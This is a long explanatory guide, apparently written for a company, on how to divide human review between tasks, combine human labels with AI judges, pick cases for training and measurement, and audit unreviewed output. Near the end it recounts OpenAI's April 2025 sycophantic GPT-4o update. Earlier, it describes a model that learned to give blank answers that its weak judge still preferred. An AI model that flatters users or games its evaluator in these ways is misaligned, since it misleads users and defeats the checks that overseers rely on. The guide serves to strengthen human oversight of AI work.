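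Pooling evidence across tasks can make a pilot more reliable. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) does this, using evidence from other tasks to supplement the data for a task that has very little. The paper divides up a model's attempts at a benchmark, but the same idea would work for human labels.

The company can get estimates from past data before it buys any new labels. Ye and Yoganarasimhan trained a model on earlier questions that both people and an AI had answered, to predict A from a question's wording and answer options. They tested it on held-out questions from two surveys.

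| | Behavioural economics survey | US election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and actual rankings of A | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Fall in squared error from using AI labels alone | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Fall from using AI labels and dividing people by predicted A | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Fall if A were known exactly | 14.5% | 17.1% |

All three reductions are relative to dividing people equally across tasks and ignoring the AI. Most of the gain came from choosing which tasks to assign people to, even though the predictions for the election survey were fairly rough. Wrong predictions made the estimates less precise but did not bias them.

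Moderate mistakes in estimating A do little harm under the Neyman rule, because the rule uses the square root of A. If the invented company thought A for medication was 0.01 or 0.16 instead of 0.04, its weighted error would rise by only 5%. Wrongly estimating A as zero is much worse, because the task then gets no labels.

Past data is the best starting point for a company that already has labels on similar tasks. It is less useful for new kinds of work, and the company should check it whenever the model or the AI judge changes. Online learning suits a company whose reviewers work every day, because the company can recalculate the division between batches. Ye and colleagues updated theirs after every label, though, and left batches to future work. If each order of labels takes weeks to arrive, a pilot may be the only practical choice, and it should be large.

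These methods also work well together. The company could use past data for its first estimates of A, buy a minimum number of labels for every task, and update the estimates after each batch. For tasks with few new labels, it should keep the estimates close to the historical ones.

### Adding minimums and caps

The Neyman rule can give a task too few labels to reveal a problem, or more than the available specialists can produce. Before using it, the company should set aside the reviews that safety or the law requires. It can then add limits to the rest of the budget as follows:

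1. Apply the Neyman rule to all the tasks.
2. If any task is above its cap, set it to the cap, subtract its cost from the budget and apply the rule to the other tasks. Repeat until no task is above its cap.
3. If any remaining task is below its minimum, set it to the minimum and subtract its cost. Then repeat step 2 for all the tasks not fixed at their minimums, including any that were at their caps, because there is now less money to divide.
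4. Stop when every task is within its limits.

*Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation* (2021) proves that the procedure gives the best division when there are only caps. *Recursive Neyman Algorithm for Optimum Sample Allocation under Box Constraints* (Wesołowski, Wieczorkowski and Wójciak, 2023) extends it to minimums and caps together. Both papers express the budget as a total number of labels, but the procedure also works for a budget in dollars if the company converts each minimum and cap into dollars.

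Suppose the invented company wants at least 300 labels on every task. Summaries start with 200, so the company raises them to 300 and divides the remaining $11,100 between the other two tasks. That reduces refunds to 297, so it raises them to 300 too. Medication gets the remaining $9,900, which buys 396 labels. The weighted error rises by only 0.3%, and the company gets more protection against a bad estimate of A.

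A cap on specialists' time can raise the error much more. Suppose there is no minimum, but pharmacists have only 60 hours and need 12 minutes per answer, so they can label 300 answers instead of 400. The procedure spends the remaining $3,900 on 557 summaries and 836 refund decisions, and the weighted error rises by 21%.

Most of that extra spending is wasteful. Based on the dollar losses given earlier, the last dollar spent on summaries or refunds saves only 13 cents. The company would do better to stop at 200 summaries and 300 refund decisions and keep the other $2,500. Another medication label would save about $44, so the company could also offer pharmacists overtime at up to that much per label, instead of the usual $25.

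Separate caps don't work if the same specialists cover several tasks, because the company also has to divide their hours. One solution is to raise the cost of their labels in the Neyman rule until the plan fits the hours available, while still counting the real price against the budget. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a more general method that can handle several budgets at once and choose between AI judges with different prices. Standard optimisation software can solve the resulting problem.

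## Choosing which cases within a task people judge

Once the company has divided its budget between tasks, it knows how many refund decisions people will judge this month, but it still has to pick which ones. The best choice depends on how it will use the judgments. To measure how often the model is right, the company needs a sample that represents the whole month's decisions. Improving the model requires cases the model can learn from, which may be very unusual.

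A sample that is good for training a model can be useless for estimating its error rate. Suppose a model gets 2% of refund decisions wrong, and people judge the 400 decisions that look hardest and find that 100 are wrong. Those corrections may be excellent training data, but the 25% error rate in the sample isn't the model's overall error rate, which can't be calculated from those 400 cases alone.

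### Measuring a model with an uneven sample

The company can still look harder at difficult cases when it measures a model, as long as it picks them by chance and records the odds. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, work out how to do this. An AI judge labels every output, and the company then

1. gives each output a chance of human review, which is higher where the judge is less certain
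2. draws outputs at random according to those chances
3. divides each correction (the human label minus the AI label) by that output's chance of review
4. adds the corrections up, divides by the total number of outputs, and adds the result to the average AI label.

As a formula,

estimate = average over all outputs of [AI label + (human label − AI label) / π],

where π is the output's chance of review and the second term is zero for outputs that nobody reviewed. If every output has the same chance, this is ordinary prediction-powered inference.

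Suppose an AI judge marks 10,000 refund decisions right or wrong. It has high confidence in 7,500 of its labels, of which 1% are wrong, and low confidence in the other 2,500, of which 25% are wrong. The company has people review 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, for a total of 150 + 250 = 400 labels. They will disagree with the judge on about 64 of these, or 16%, although only 7% of all the judge's labels are wrong. The company can correct for this by weighting each reviewed label by one divided by its chance of review. Each high-confidence label then counts as 50 labels and each low-confidence label as 10, so the estimate is 1.5 × 50 + 62.5 × 10 = 700 mistakes in 10,000.

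The uneven sample also makes the estimate more precise. The variance is

(1/N) × [Var(human) + average of (human label − AI label)² × (1/π − 1)],

and the company can reduce it by raising π where the judge makes the most mistakes. In the example, the average of (human label − AI label)²/π is 1.75 if the company reviews 4% of all outputs at random, and 1 if it reviews 2% and 10%. A random sample would need 700 labels to match these 400.

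The ideal probability of having a person review an output is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that output. For pass-or-fail labels, the expected squared error is the probability that the judge is wrong, so an output that is 25 times as likely to have a wrong label should be five times as likely to be reviewed.

The company has to estimate those probabilities. If the judge gives an output a probability p of passing, Zrnic and Candès measure its uncertainty as twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. For numerical scores, they train a second model on past human labels to predict how far off the judge will be. That model should learn from different labels than the judge did, or it will underestimate the judge's mistakes.

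In tests on opinion polls, census records and protein data, the method needed up to 80% fewer human labels than a conventional sample. But the conventional sample used no AI labels, so the figure doesn't show how much of the reduction came from choosing uncertain cases.

In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) found that choosing cases by uncertainty added very little. They reran the original code on its post-election survey. That code sets each case's chance of review halfway between a chance based on uncertainty and a chance that is the same for every case. When they ignored uncertainty, the range around the estimate became slightly narrower. Results were similar on two other real datasets and a simulated one.

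Misplaced confidence may be one reason, though Sfyraki and Wang doubt it is the whole explanation. Suppose the judge is wrong on 10% of its high-confidence refund labels instead of 1%. The table shows the part of the variance that depends on how the company picks cases, with random selection set to 100.

| Chance of review (high confidence, low confidence) | 1% of high-confidence labels wrong | 10% of high-confidence labels wrong |
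|---|---|---|
| Same for all (4%, 4%) | 100 | 100 |
| Based on uncertainty (2%, 10%) | 57 | 127 |
| Halfway between (3%, 7%) | 65 | 99 |

The estimate is right on average under all three rules. But when the judge's confidence is misplaced, a few large corrections make the uncertainty-based estimate less precise than one from a random sample. The halfway rule is a good default because it keeps most of the gain in precision when the confidence is accurate and loses no precision here when it isn't.

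### How many outputs to send to people

If AI labels cost money too, the company also has to decide how many of each to buy. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive two rules for this. Under the simpler one, the judge labels every output in the sample and people label a fixed share of them, chosen at random. The best share is

p = √[(c_AI / c_human) × M / (V − M)],

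where c_AI and c_human are the prices of the two kinds of label, V is the variance of the human labels, and M is the average squared difference between human and AI labels. If M is at least V × c_human / (c_human + c_AI), the AI labels aren't worth buying and people should label everything in the sample.

For pass-or-fail labels, M is the share of outputs on which people and the judge disagree. Suppose an AI label costs 1% as much as a human one, and people pass half of the outputs, so V is 0.25. The last column of the table shows what the company would spend to reach a given precision, compared with using people alone.

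| Average squared AI error (M) | Share sent to people | Spending compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 29% |
| 0.15 | 12% | 70% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 88% |
| 0.2475 or more | 100% | 100% |

The ticket-summary judge from earlier disagrees with people on only 7.5% of summaries, a lower rate than in the second row, but V is only 0.09 because people pass 90% of those summaries. At the same relative prices, the company should send 22% of the summaries to people, which would save just 9%. This formula gives AI labels full weight. Using the best weight of 0.57 instead would raise the saving to about 27%.

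Under the second rule, the chance of human review varies between cases. It rises with the square root of the judge's expected squared error, up to a threshold above which people review every case. This helps only if the judge is much more reliable on some cases than on others. If a pass-or-fail judge is nearly always right, its reliability can't vary much between cases.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both rules on Chatbot Arena, a public collection of comparisons between chatbots' answers. They estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1, aiming for a typical error of five percentage points. The second rule needed about 40% of the budget required when using expensive labels alone, and about 50% when the data included only the cases where the cheap judge was most or least certain.

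However, the labels standing in for human judgments in this test came from another AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the judge was a smaller model trained to predict Gemini's choices. People are probably harder to predict. A second test used real human labels, which recorded whether an answer was correct and supported by its source. In that test, both rules beat using human labels alone, but varying the share was little better than keeping it fixed, because the judge's uncertainty estimates hardly varied.

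Both rules also require the company to know V and M before it has collected any labels. It can use values from a similar task, as in the Chatbot Arena test, which used comparisons between other models. Otherwise, it can have people label the first 200 outputs and estimate V and M from those labels.

The second option can require as many human labels as the rule would save. If two chatbots are about equally good, 100 human labels are enough to estimate the win rate with a typical error of five percentage points. A company that wanted that precision but labelled 200 outputs to set up the rule would already have a more precise estimate than it needed. The rules are more useful when the company needs high precision or can reuse figures from the previous model's evaluation.

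Angelopoulos and colleagues add that learning which labels are doubtful may be harder than learning how good the judge is on average. The fixed share beat human labels alone in all their experiments, so a company should start with a fixed share and vary it only when it has evidence that the judge's confidence predicts whether its labels are correct.

*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several AI judges with different prices. The method chooses which judges to run on each case, then sets the probability that a person will review it. One test checked AI-written hospital summaries against patients' laboratory results. The method predicted the judges' mistakes from 11 simple features, such as a note's length, so it didn't have to run a judge to tell whether that judge was likely to be wrong. How much precision improved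 depended on the prices and the budget. But the method needs a set of fully labelled cases to start with, and the researchers didn't count those against the budget.

### Choosing cases that teach a model

For training, the company wants the labels that will improve the model most, even if they don't represent its work. For a reward model, the simplest method is uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs of answers where the predicted chance that one beats the other is closest to 50%.

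An average prediction of 50% can mean two different things, though. Suppose the company trains several reward models on different samples of its data. If they all predict 50%, people are probably divided, and another label will add little information. If half of them predict 90% and half predict 10%, a label will help show which half is right. A method called BALD measures this difference by calculating how much information a label is expected to provide about which reward model is right. The answer is zero bits in the first case and 0.53 bits in the second, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

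Christiano and colleagues chose their video clips by a rough version of this idea, with mixed results. One weakness is that the highest-ranked pairs may all be alike, so that the second label repeats the lesson of the first. Fisher-information designs avoid this by scoring a whole batch of pairs together. The information in a batch is the matrix

I = sum over pairs of p(1 − p) × d dᵀ,

where p is the predicted chance that the first answer wins and d lists the differences between the two answers' features. The most common version, a D-optimal design, picks the batch whose matrix has the largest determinant.

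Suppose answers have only two features, length and accuracy, and the company can afford ten comparisons. The answers in each pair differ by one unit in one feature, and p is 50%. Ten pairs that differ only in length give a determinant of 2.5 × 0 = 0, because they contain no information about accuracy. Nine pairs about length and one about accuracy give 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.56, and five of each give 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56. Close contests also give more information, because the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even match but less than 0.05 when one answer has a 95% chance of winning.

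Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare the lopsided case to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. They tested eight ways of picking pairs, using answers from three language models. Two D-optimal designs did best and were the most stable, and they did better with small batches and frequent retraining. However, existing reward models supplied all the labels, so the training data lacked the inconsistency of human judgments.

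Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that these designs still waste labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. Suppose the estimated lead of one answer over the other is 3 points, give or take 2, in one pair and 0.2 points, give or take 0.5, in a second pair. The first estimate is less precise, but the winner of that pair is hardly in doubt. Zhao and Jun therefore rank pairs by the margin of error minus the size of the lead, which gives −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

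In an idealised problem with 100 unrelated pairs, of which 99 have clear winners and one has a lead of only 0.1, their rule needs on the order of 200 labels, while a rule based only on the margin of error needs on the order of 10,000. Their rule also did better than existing methods on real preference data. But it aims to get every winner right, which a company may not care about. If two replies to a customer are almost equally good, the company loses little by training on the worse one.

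### Finding the labels that an AI judge got wrong

Many companies already have AI labels for all of their training data, and want people to correct the worst ones. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a way to find them. Their method works as follows:

1. An AI judge compares every pair of answers and labels one the winner.
2. The company trains a reward model on those labels.
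3. For each pair, it calculates the reward gap, which is the score of the labelled winner minus the score of the labelled loser.
4. It sorts the pairs by their gaps. People label a batch near the bottom, where the gaps are small or negative.
5. It trains a new reward model on the human labels and the AI labels with large gaps, leaving out the doubtful ones. Then it repeats the process from step 3.

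A reward model can reveal mistakes in its own training data because it mostly learns the common patterns. If the AI judge usually prefers summaries that mention the refund request, the reward model will score those higher. A pair in which the judge chose the summary without the request will then have a negative gap, meaning the chosen summary scores lower than the rejected one. When a gap is very negative, the method reverses the label without human review.

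Xu and colleagues tried this on two public datasets, using GPT-4o as the judge. HH-RLHF contains conversations in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful answer, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts.

| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with GPT-4o's labels | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy after targeted human labelling | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Share of pairs that needed human labels | 6% | 7% |
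| Win rate of a model trained on the targeted labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate of a model trained on human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The win rates are against the same starting model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge. Based on these win rates, Xu and colleagues claim the method matches full human labelling with 6–7% of the effort. On HH-RLHF, each targeted label also raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as a randomly placed one, and on TL;DR it raised accuracy 5.3 times as much.

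The claim is weaker than it sounds because some of the "human" labels had been changed to match a model's predictions. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the original human labels, then reversed every label that contradicted the model's predictions, which changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They did this because both datasets contain many mistakes, and models trained on the reversed labels did win more often. But the reversals also made the labels more consistent and probably easier for another reward model to learn. A company that asked real people about its most doubtful pairs would get messier answers.

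Besides choosing which pairs people labelled, the method included each human label four times in the training data and left out doubtful AI labels. In a test with GPT-4o mini as the judge, five rounds of targeted labelling raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without the repetition and filtering, the same amount of labelling raised it to only 75.8%. Xu and colleagues describe the random comparison as simply mixing human labels in with the AI ones, so some of the 15.9-fold advantage may come from how the method used its labels.

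### When random selection does as well

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, got a much less encouraging result. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons of the models' own answers, all labelled by an AI judge. They chose the pairs either at random or by first picking the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in estimated reward.

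The selective method had no consistent advantage over random selection. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, a small model trained on random pairs beat the model it started from in 85% of comparisons in a harmlessness test, compared with 66% when the selective method was used. With a strong reward model as the judge, the two methods were almost level. In one other case the selective method led 76% to 55%, but both methods' results varied widely from run to run.

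Selection also lengthened each cycle of choosing pairs and training on them from nine seconds to 181, or about 20 times as long. That is a serious slowdown when an AI judge supplies the labels, but it matters much less if people do, since three minutes of computing adds little to the time needed for a batch of expert comparisons that take an hour each.

The selective method did offer some protection against collapse, in which a model learns to score well with a weak judge but loses its general abilities. In one run, the model Gemma-2B wrote shorter and shorter answers until all 16 test answers were blank. Its judge still preferred them to the starting model's answers more than 70% of the time.

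With two of the weaker judges, random selection lowered Gemma-2B's scores on general tests by an average of 10 and 12 points, while the selective method changed them by less than half a point. Oh and colleagues say that the benefit mostly disappeared with stronger models, but their figures include an exception. With the weakest judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 11.5 points under random selection and 0.9 under the selective method. Each average covers only three runs, so one or two collapsed runs could account for this exception.

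This result and RLTHF's can both be right because the labels served different purposes. In RLTHF, human labels replaced AI labels that were already in the training data. If the AI judge is wrong on a quarter of the pairs, 1,000 human labels on randomly chosen pairs will correct about 250 mistakes. The same number of labels on pairs where the judge is wrong half the time will correct about 500.

In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the AI judge labelled the pairs the method picked, and the other pairs stayed out of the training data. Selection could help only by finding pairs that taught the model more, because there were no existing labels to correct. Random pairs of the model's own current answers may already teach it most of what it can learn from that judge.

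Oh and colleagues also tested only one selective method, which deliberately chose lopsided pairs, close to the opposite of what Shen and colleagues and Zhao and Jun recommend. The result is a good reason to include random selection in every comparison of methods, but it doesn't show that a D-optimal design would fail, or that random cases are the best ones for people to judge when an AI judge has already labelled everything.

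### Mistakes made with high confidence

Methods that select cases by uncertainty can miss mistakes the AI judge makes with high confidence. Suppose the judge confidently approves every refund claim that comes with a photo, even when the photo shows ordinary wear. Uncertainty sampling would skip these claims. RLTHF would probably miss them too, because a reward model trained on the judge's labels would learn to favor claims with photos. The reward gaps would be large, and RLTHF would keep the wrong labels among its most trusted training data.

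Xu and colleagues do have people check some pairs with large gaps at the start, but less than 0.1% of the data. For 40,000 pairs, that is fewer than 40. If 2% of the trusted labels were wrong, a check of 40 would have a 45% chance of finding no errors.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the damage such mistakes do when a model learns to reason without an answer key. The model attempts each mathematics problem several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards the attempts that match it. If the most common answer is wrong, the model becomes more likely to give it again, so the labels get worse as training goes on. In the experiments, performance rose, then collapsed. When the researchers removed the wrong labels, training stayed stable.

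Agreement between a model's attempts at a problem is a poor guide to which labels need checking. Suppose the right answer is 15, but the model gets 12 in six of eight attempts and 15 in the other two. The training method gives each attempt an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely.

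| | Advantage of each "12" | Advantage of each "15" |
|---|---|---|
| Label is 12 (the majority answer) | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Label is 15 (the right answer) | −0.58 | +1.73 |

The wrong label pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues measure the harm by the distance between the two sets of advantages, which is 5.7 here. If three attempts at another problem give 12, one gives 15, and the other four all give different answers, the attempts agree much less. Uncertainty sampling would pick that problem first, but its distance is only 4.5.

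Calculating the distance requires the right answer, so Wang and colleagues predict it instead. Their method, CARE, uses the correct answers obtained so far to train two small classifiers. The first predicts whether a majority answer is right. For problems where it probably isn't, the second predicts how much a correction would change the training. CARE obtains correct answers where the predicted change is largest, keeps the majority answers predicted most likely to be right, and drops the other problems. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

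| Source of training labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Correct answers for a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Correct answers for 20%, chosen by uncertainty | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| Correct answers for 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| Correct answers for every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Choosing cases by uncertainty did about as well as choosing them at random, and neither did much better than collecting no answers. CARE recovered most of the gain from a full answer key on the smallest and largest models, and over half of it on the remaining model.

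Part of CARE's advantage came from dropping doubtful labels, since the random and uncertainty-based methods kept a majority answer for every problem they didn't check. Both improved when they trained only on the checked answers, though CARE still beat most of the alternatives. The correct answers came from an answer key, but human labels on refunds would contain mistakes, and the classifiers would learn from those too.

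### A sampling plan for refund decisions

CARE's classifiers need examples of confident mistakes to learn from, and the company can't find those by checking only the cases that look doubtful. Suppose it can afford 600 labels on refund decisions this month. It could use 300 for measurement, giving every output a known chance of review that is halfway between an equal chance and one based on uncertainty. Reviewers would then always check some high-confidence labels. If the judge has been approving worn goods because of a photo, the company may discover this in the sample and can then search for similar claims.

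The other 300 labels could go to cases where a mistake in the AI label seems likely and would do the most damage in training. The company should leave these cases out of its error-rate estimate. It picked them deliberately, so it can't weight them by dividing by a known chance of review. The company can add the measurement labels to the training data once it no longer needs them to test the model.

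The company should also check whether targeting makes the judge more accurate. In the first few months, it could pick the cases for 150 of the 300 training labels at random and target the other 150, train one copy of the judge on each half, and compare the copies on the measurement sample. If their verdicts differ on 6% of cases, a gap of less than about three points in accuracy could easily be due to chance, so the company may need to combine several months' results. If the copy trained on targeted cases is still no more accurate, the company should pick its training cases at random, which is simpler.

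## Auditing unreviewed work and managing reviewers' workload

Most outputs still reach users without human review. An AI judge labels every output, and people check the ones it flags as doubtful. To find out what the judge misses, the company also needs people to check a random sample of outputs from every task, called an audit sample, regardless of how the judge labeled them.

### Errors that nobody flags

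Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs and the judge flags 500 of them. People check those 500 and find 200 errors. If 2% of the other 9,500 outputs are wrong, another 190 errors went out that don't appear in the company's records. Checking 300 random unflagged outputs would turn up about six of them. The records can even improve as the work gets worse. If a new model makes fewer mistakes that the judge can detect and more that it can't, the judge will flag fewer outputs.

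AI judges often miss omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tried five kinds of fixes on AI judges of clinical notes, including rewording the prompt and taking several votes. None made the judges good at identifying notes with omissions. The paper cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They did about as well on omissions as on other errors. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that human audits can reveal omissions that AI judges would keep missing.

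AI agents' failures often go unflagged too. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model read the full records of 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, evidence against the mistake had appeared before the failure, but a problem was flagged in only 31%. The mistakes typically began about a fifth of the way through, so auditors should read the whole run, not just its result.

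The company should draw the sample before anyone looks at the judge's verdicts, and mix it with the flagged outputs so that reviewers can't tell which are which. *PaperAnchor* (2026), which tests ways of checking the numbers in AI-written drafts, drew 300 numbers at random in this way. One human checker found 13 errors. A program that recomputed the numbers had caught 11 of them, and an AI auditor had caught two. In an earlier, non-random audit, AI auditors could see how the program had computed each number. A blind second audit of the contested cases disagreed with 17 of the 40 errors they reported.

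If the company has capacity for extra checks, it can use a first batch to decide where to make the rest. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audited AI labels on 650 LinkedIn records and found 73 cases that the AI had missed and 14 that it had wrongly flagged. The misses caused about 91% of the bias in the final estimate, though the true share could be anywhere from 57% to 99%, so further checks belonged among the records the AI had not flagged. In a simulation where the AI's errors were random, misses caused only 12% of the bias, so the flagged records needed more checks.

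### How many clean checks are enough

If a share p of outputs is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a sample of n items contains no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. A clean sample of 600 supports a limit of 0.5%, and one of 3,000 supports 0.1%. For *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 31 answers that an AI judge had passed and found no missed errors, but a sample that small still allows an error rate of about 10%. The researchers picked those answers from particular groups, so the limit doesn't apply to the judge's work as a whole.

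Each error that the reviewers find raises the number of checks needed.

| Errors found | Checks needed to support 0.5% | Checks needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 950 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 1,260 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 1,550 | 7,750 |

A good model can easily fail the 600-check test. If its true error rate is 0.1%, well below the 0.5% limit, there is a 45% chance that 600 checks will find at least one error. The company should choose the number of checks in advance and allow for an error or two. If it stops as soon as the results look good, the limit will be too low.

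The arithmetic also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 80%, the company has to divide the limit by 0.8, so 600 clean checks support a limit of 0.63%, and a limit of 0.5% requires 750 clean checks. If they catch only 40%, it requires 1,500.

Checks from different months can count towards the same total if the model, its users and the standard stay the same. At 100 checks a month, the company needs six months to reach 600. If it replaces the model every two months, it never gets past 200 checks on any version, and the best it can support is 1.5%.

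### When the tolerable rate is too low to test

Suppose the company can tolerate only one wrong medication answer in 100,000. To confirm that the model meets this limit, reviewers would need to check 300,000 answers without finding an error. That is every answer the model gives in two and a half years, and at $6 each, the checks would cost $1.8 million.

The company could instead keep having a pharmacist read every answer before it goes out. That would reduce the error rate, but not to one in 100,000. If one answer in 200 is wrong and pharmacists catch 80% of the errors, one answer in 1,000 still goes out wrong.

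Software can prevent the harm from some errors, whatever the model writes. It could block any dose above the published maximum for the patient's age, or delay large refunds for a day so that someone can cancel them. The company then has to test a simple rule instead of a model's judgment.

Testing two safeguards separately also takes far fewer checks. Suppose reviewers find no errors in 300 random answers, so at most 1% are wrong. A separate safety check then catches all of 150 planted errors, so it misses at most 2%. Together, these limits imply that at most

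1% × 2% = 0.02%

of answers are wrong and get past the safety check, or one in 5,000. Testing that rate directly would take 15,000 clean checks. However, both limits have to hold, so the company can be only about 90% confident in the result. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones, which nobody can guarantee for mistakes that haven't happened yet.

If none of this works, the company should admit that it doesn't know whether the task is safe to leave unreviewed. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Scale AI's method for deciding whether an AI agent is fit for deployment, and one possible verdict is "insufficient evidence". In the paper's main test, an agent built on the model GLM-5.2 had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, just above the 76% target, but it failed because the evidence supported only 72.5% with 95% confidence.

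### When to change the amount of review

The company should decide in advance what will make it increase or reduce its review of a task. Otherwise, the people who want to release a model will decide how much a bad sign matters after they have seen it.

| What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|
| A new model, prompt or tool | Starts the count of clean checks again from zero and doubles the audit sample |
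| New users, languages or products | Audits them as a separate task |
| Agreement between people and the AI judge falls | Doubles the audit sample and looks for the cause |
| A serious incident | Has people review every similar output until it understands the cause |
| An expert objects but can't say exactly why | Delays the release and tests for the suspected problem |
| A long clean record | Halves the audit sample, but keeps a minimum |

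Under the rules that Chatrath and colleagues propose, a company that changes only its reliability target or the cost of review can recalculate from its existing records. If it changes its standard for good work, it can rescore saved outputs, provided the records contain everything needed to apply the new standard. If the model, its tools or its users change materially, the company has to run the system again and retest old labels and reward models.

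Agreement will vary from month to month by chance. If people and the judge normally agree on 92.5% of ticket summaries, agreement in a monthly audit of 200 will fall below 89% about 3% of the time even when nothing has changed. That makes 89% a reasonable trigger. Agreement could decline slowly and stay above 89% for months, so the company should also compare each quarter's agreement with the previous quarter's.

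The company should increase review after one bad sign but reduce it only after a long clean record, because a missed problem usually does more harm than a few unnecessary checks. A minimum of 50 checks a month gives reviewers a 92% chance of finding at least one error if the error rate jumps to 5%, but only about a 40% chance if it rises to 1%. A clean record may mean that reviewers have stopped looking carefully, so before cutting the sample, the company should plant some errors and see whether reviewers find them.

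### How OpenAI overruled its testers

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows why an expert's vague objection belongs on the list of triggers. Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety evaluations, tried the model with a small number of users, and had experts spend time talking to it in what the company informally called "vibe checks". The safety evaluations could block a launch but mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for problems such as deception and invented facts more to track progress than to block launches.

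OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not made it an explicit part of the hands-on testing. Some testers felt uneasy, mostly about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to good scores and happy users than to their concerns.

More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because users in the trials liked being agreed with. The testers' unease was a reason to find out what had changed. For example, OpenAI could have given the old and new models 200 prompts in which the user was wrong, and had experts count how often each model agreed, without telling them which model gave each answer. This test would almost certainly have detected a rise in agreement from 20% to 40%. At six minutes a prompt, it would have taken 20 hours of experts' time. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a small chance of a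 serious problem would have justified the delay.

Two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see from its monitoring that the model was misbehaving, but the update had already reached everyone. That night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. Restoring the old version took about 24 hours.

The company has since promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and, for some releases, an early trial with volunteer users. It hasn't said how strong an objection must be to block a launch. Because it didn't report how often testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, outsiders can't tell how many false alarms the new policy would cause.

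### Reviewers' time is limited

Suppose 400 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and the judge can be set to flag either 5% or 20% of the outputs. At six minutes each, people would need 1,000 hours to check all the outputs, 50 hours to check only those flagged at the 5% setting, and 200 hours at the 20% setting.

| Share flagged | Hours needed | Errors among the flagged outputs | Review time per error |
|---|---|---|---|
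| 5% | 50 | 240 | 12.5 minutes |
| 20% | 200 | 340 | 35 minutes |

Reviewers find at most 100 more errors in the extra 150 hours, which is at least an hour and a half per error. That is a good use of their time for medication errors but not for errors in ticket summaries.

Flagging more outputs can mean catching fewer errors, because reviewers have less time for each output. Suppose reviewers have 100 hours for a batch of 10,000 outputs, and they catch 80% of errors when they spend six minutes on an output but 50% when they spend three. If the 500 outputs flagged at a 5% rate contain 240 errors, reviewers would catch 192 of them in 50 hours and have another 50 hours to audit a sample of 500 unflagged outputs. If the 2,000 outputs flagged at a 20% rate contain 340 errors, reviewers would have only three minutes per output and would catch 170, with no time left for an audit.

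*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that review capacity doesn't grow just because AI agents produce more work. It adds that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, a shallow check becomes the rational choice even for someone who means to be careful. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), time spent on one draft delays all the others, so reviewers let more medium-risk drafts through unchecked as the queue grows. This happens most when risky drafts are common, which is when careful checking matters most. The result is mathematical and doesn't come from observing real reviewers, but a company can easily check whether its own reviewers speed up when the queue is long.

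The company should therefore set aside time for the audit sample, then base the number of flags on the hours left. If a high-risk task produces more flags than reviewers can handle, its outputs should wait for review. The company should have someone examine the judge's apparent false alarms before making the judge less sensitive. When people reviewed 25 apparent false alarms for *Eval-Pair Matrix*, they found that none was genuine. In most cases, the answer contained an error other than the one being tested for, or the test's label was wrong.

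Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding deliberate pauses. They also warn that people lose their skills when AI does most of the work. Judging the audit sample without seeing the AI's labels gives reviewers some practice.

### What people miss when they check

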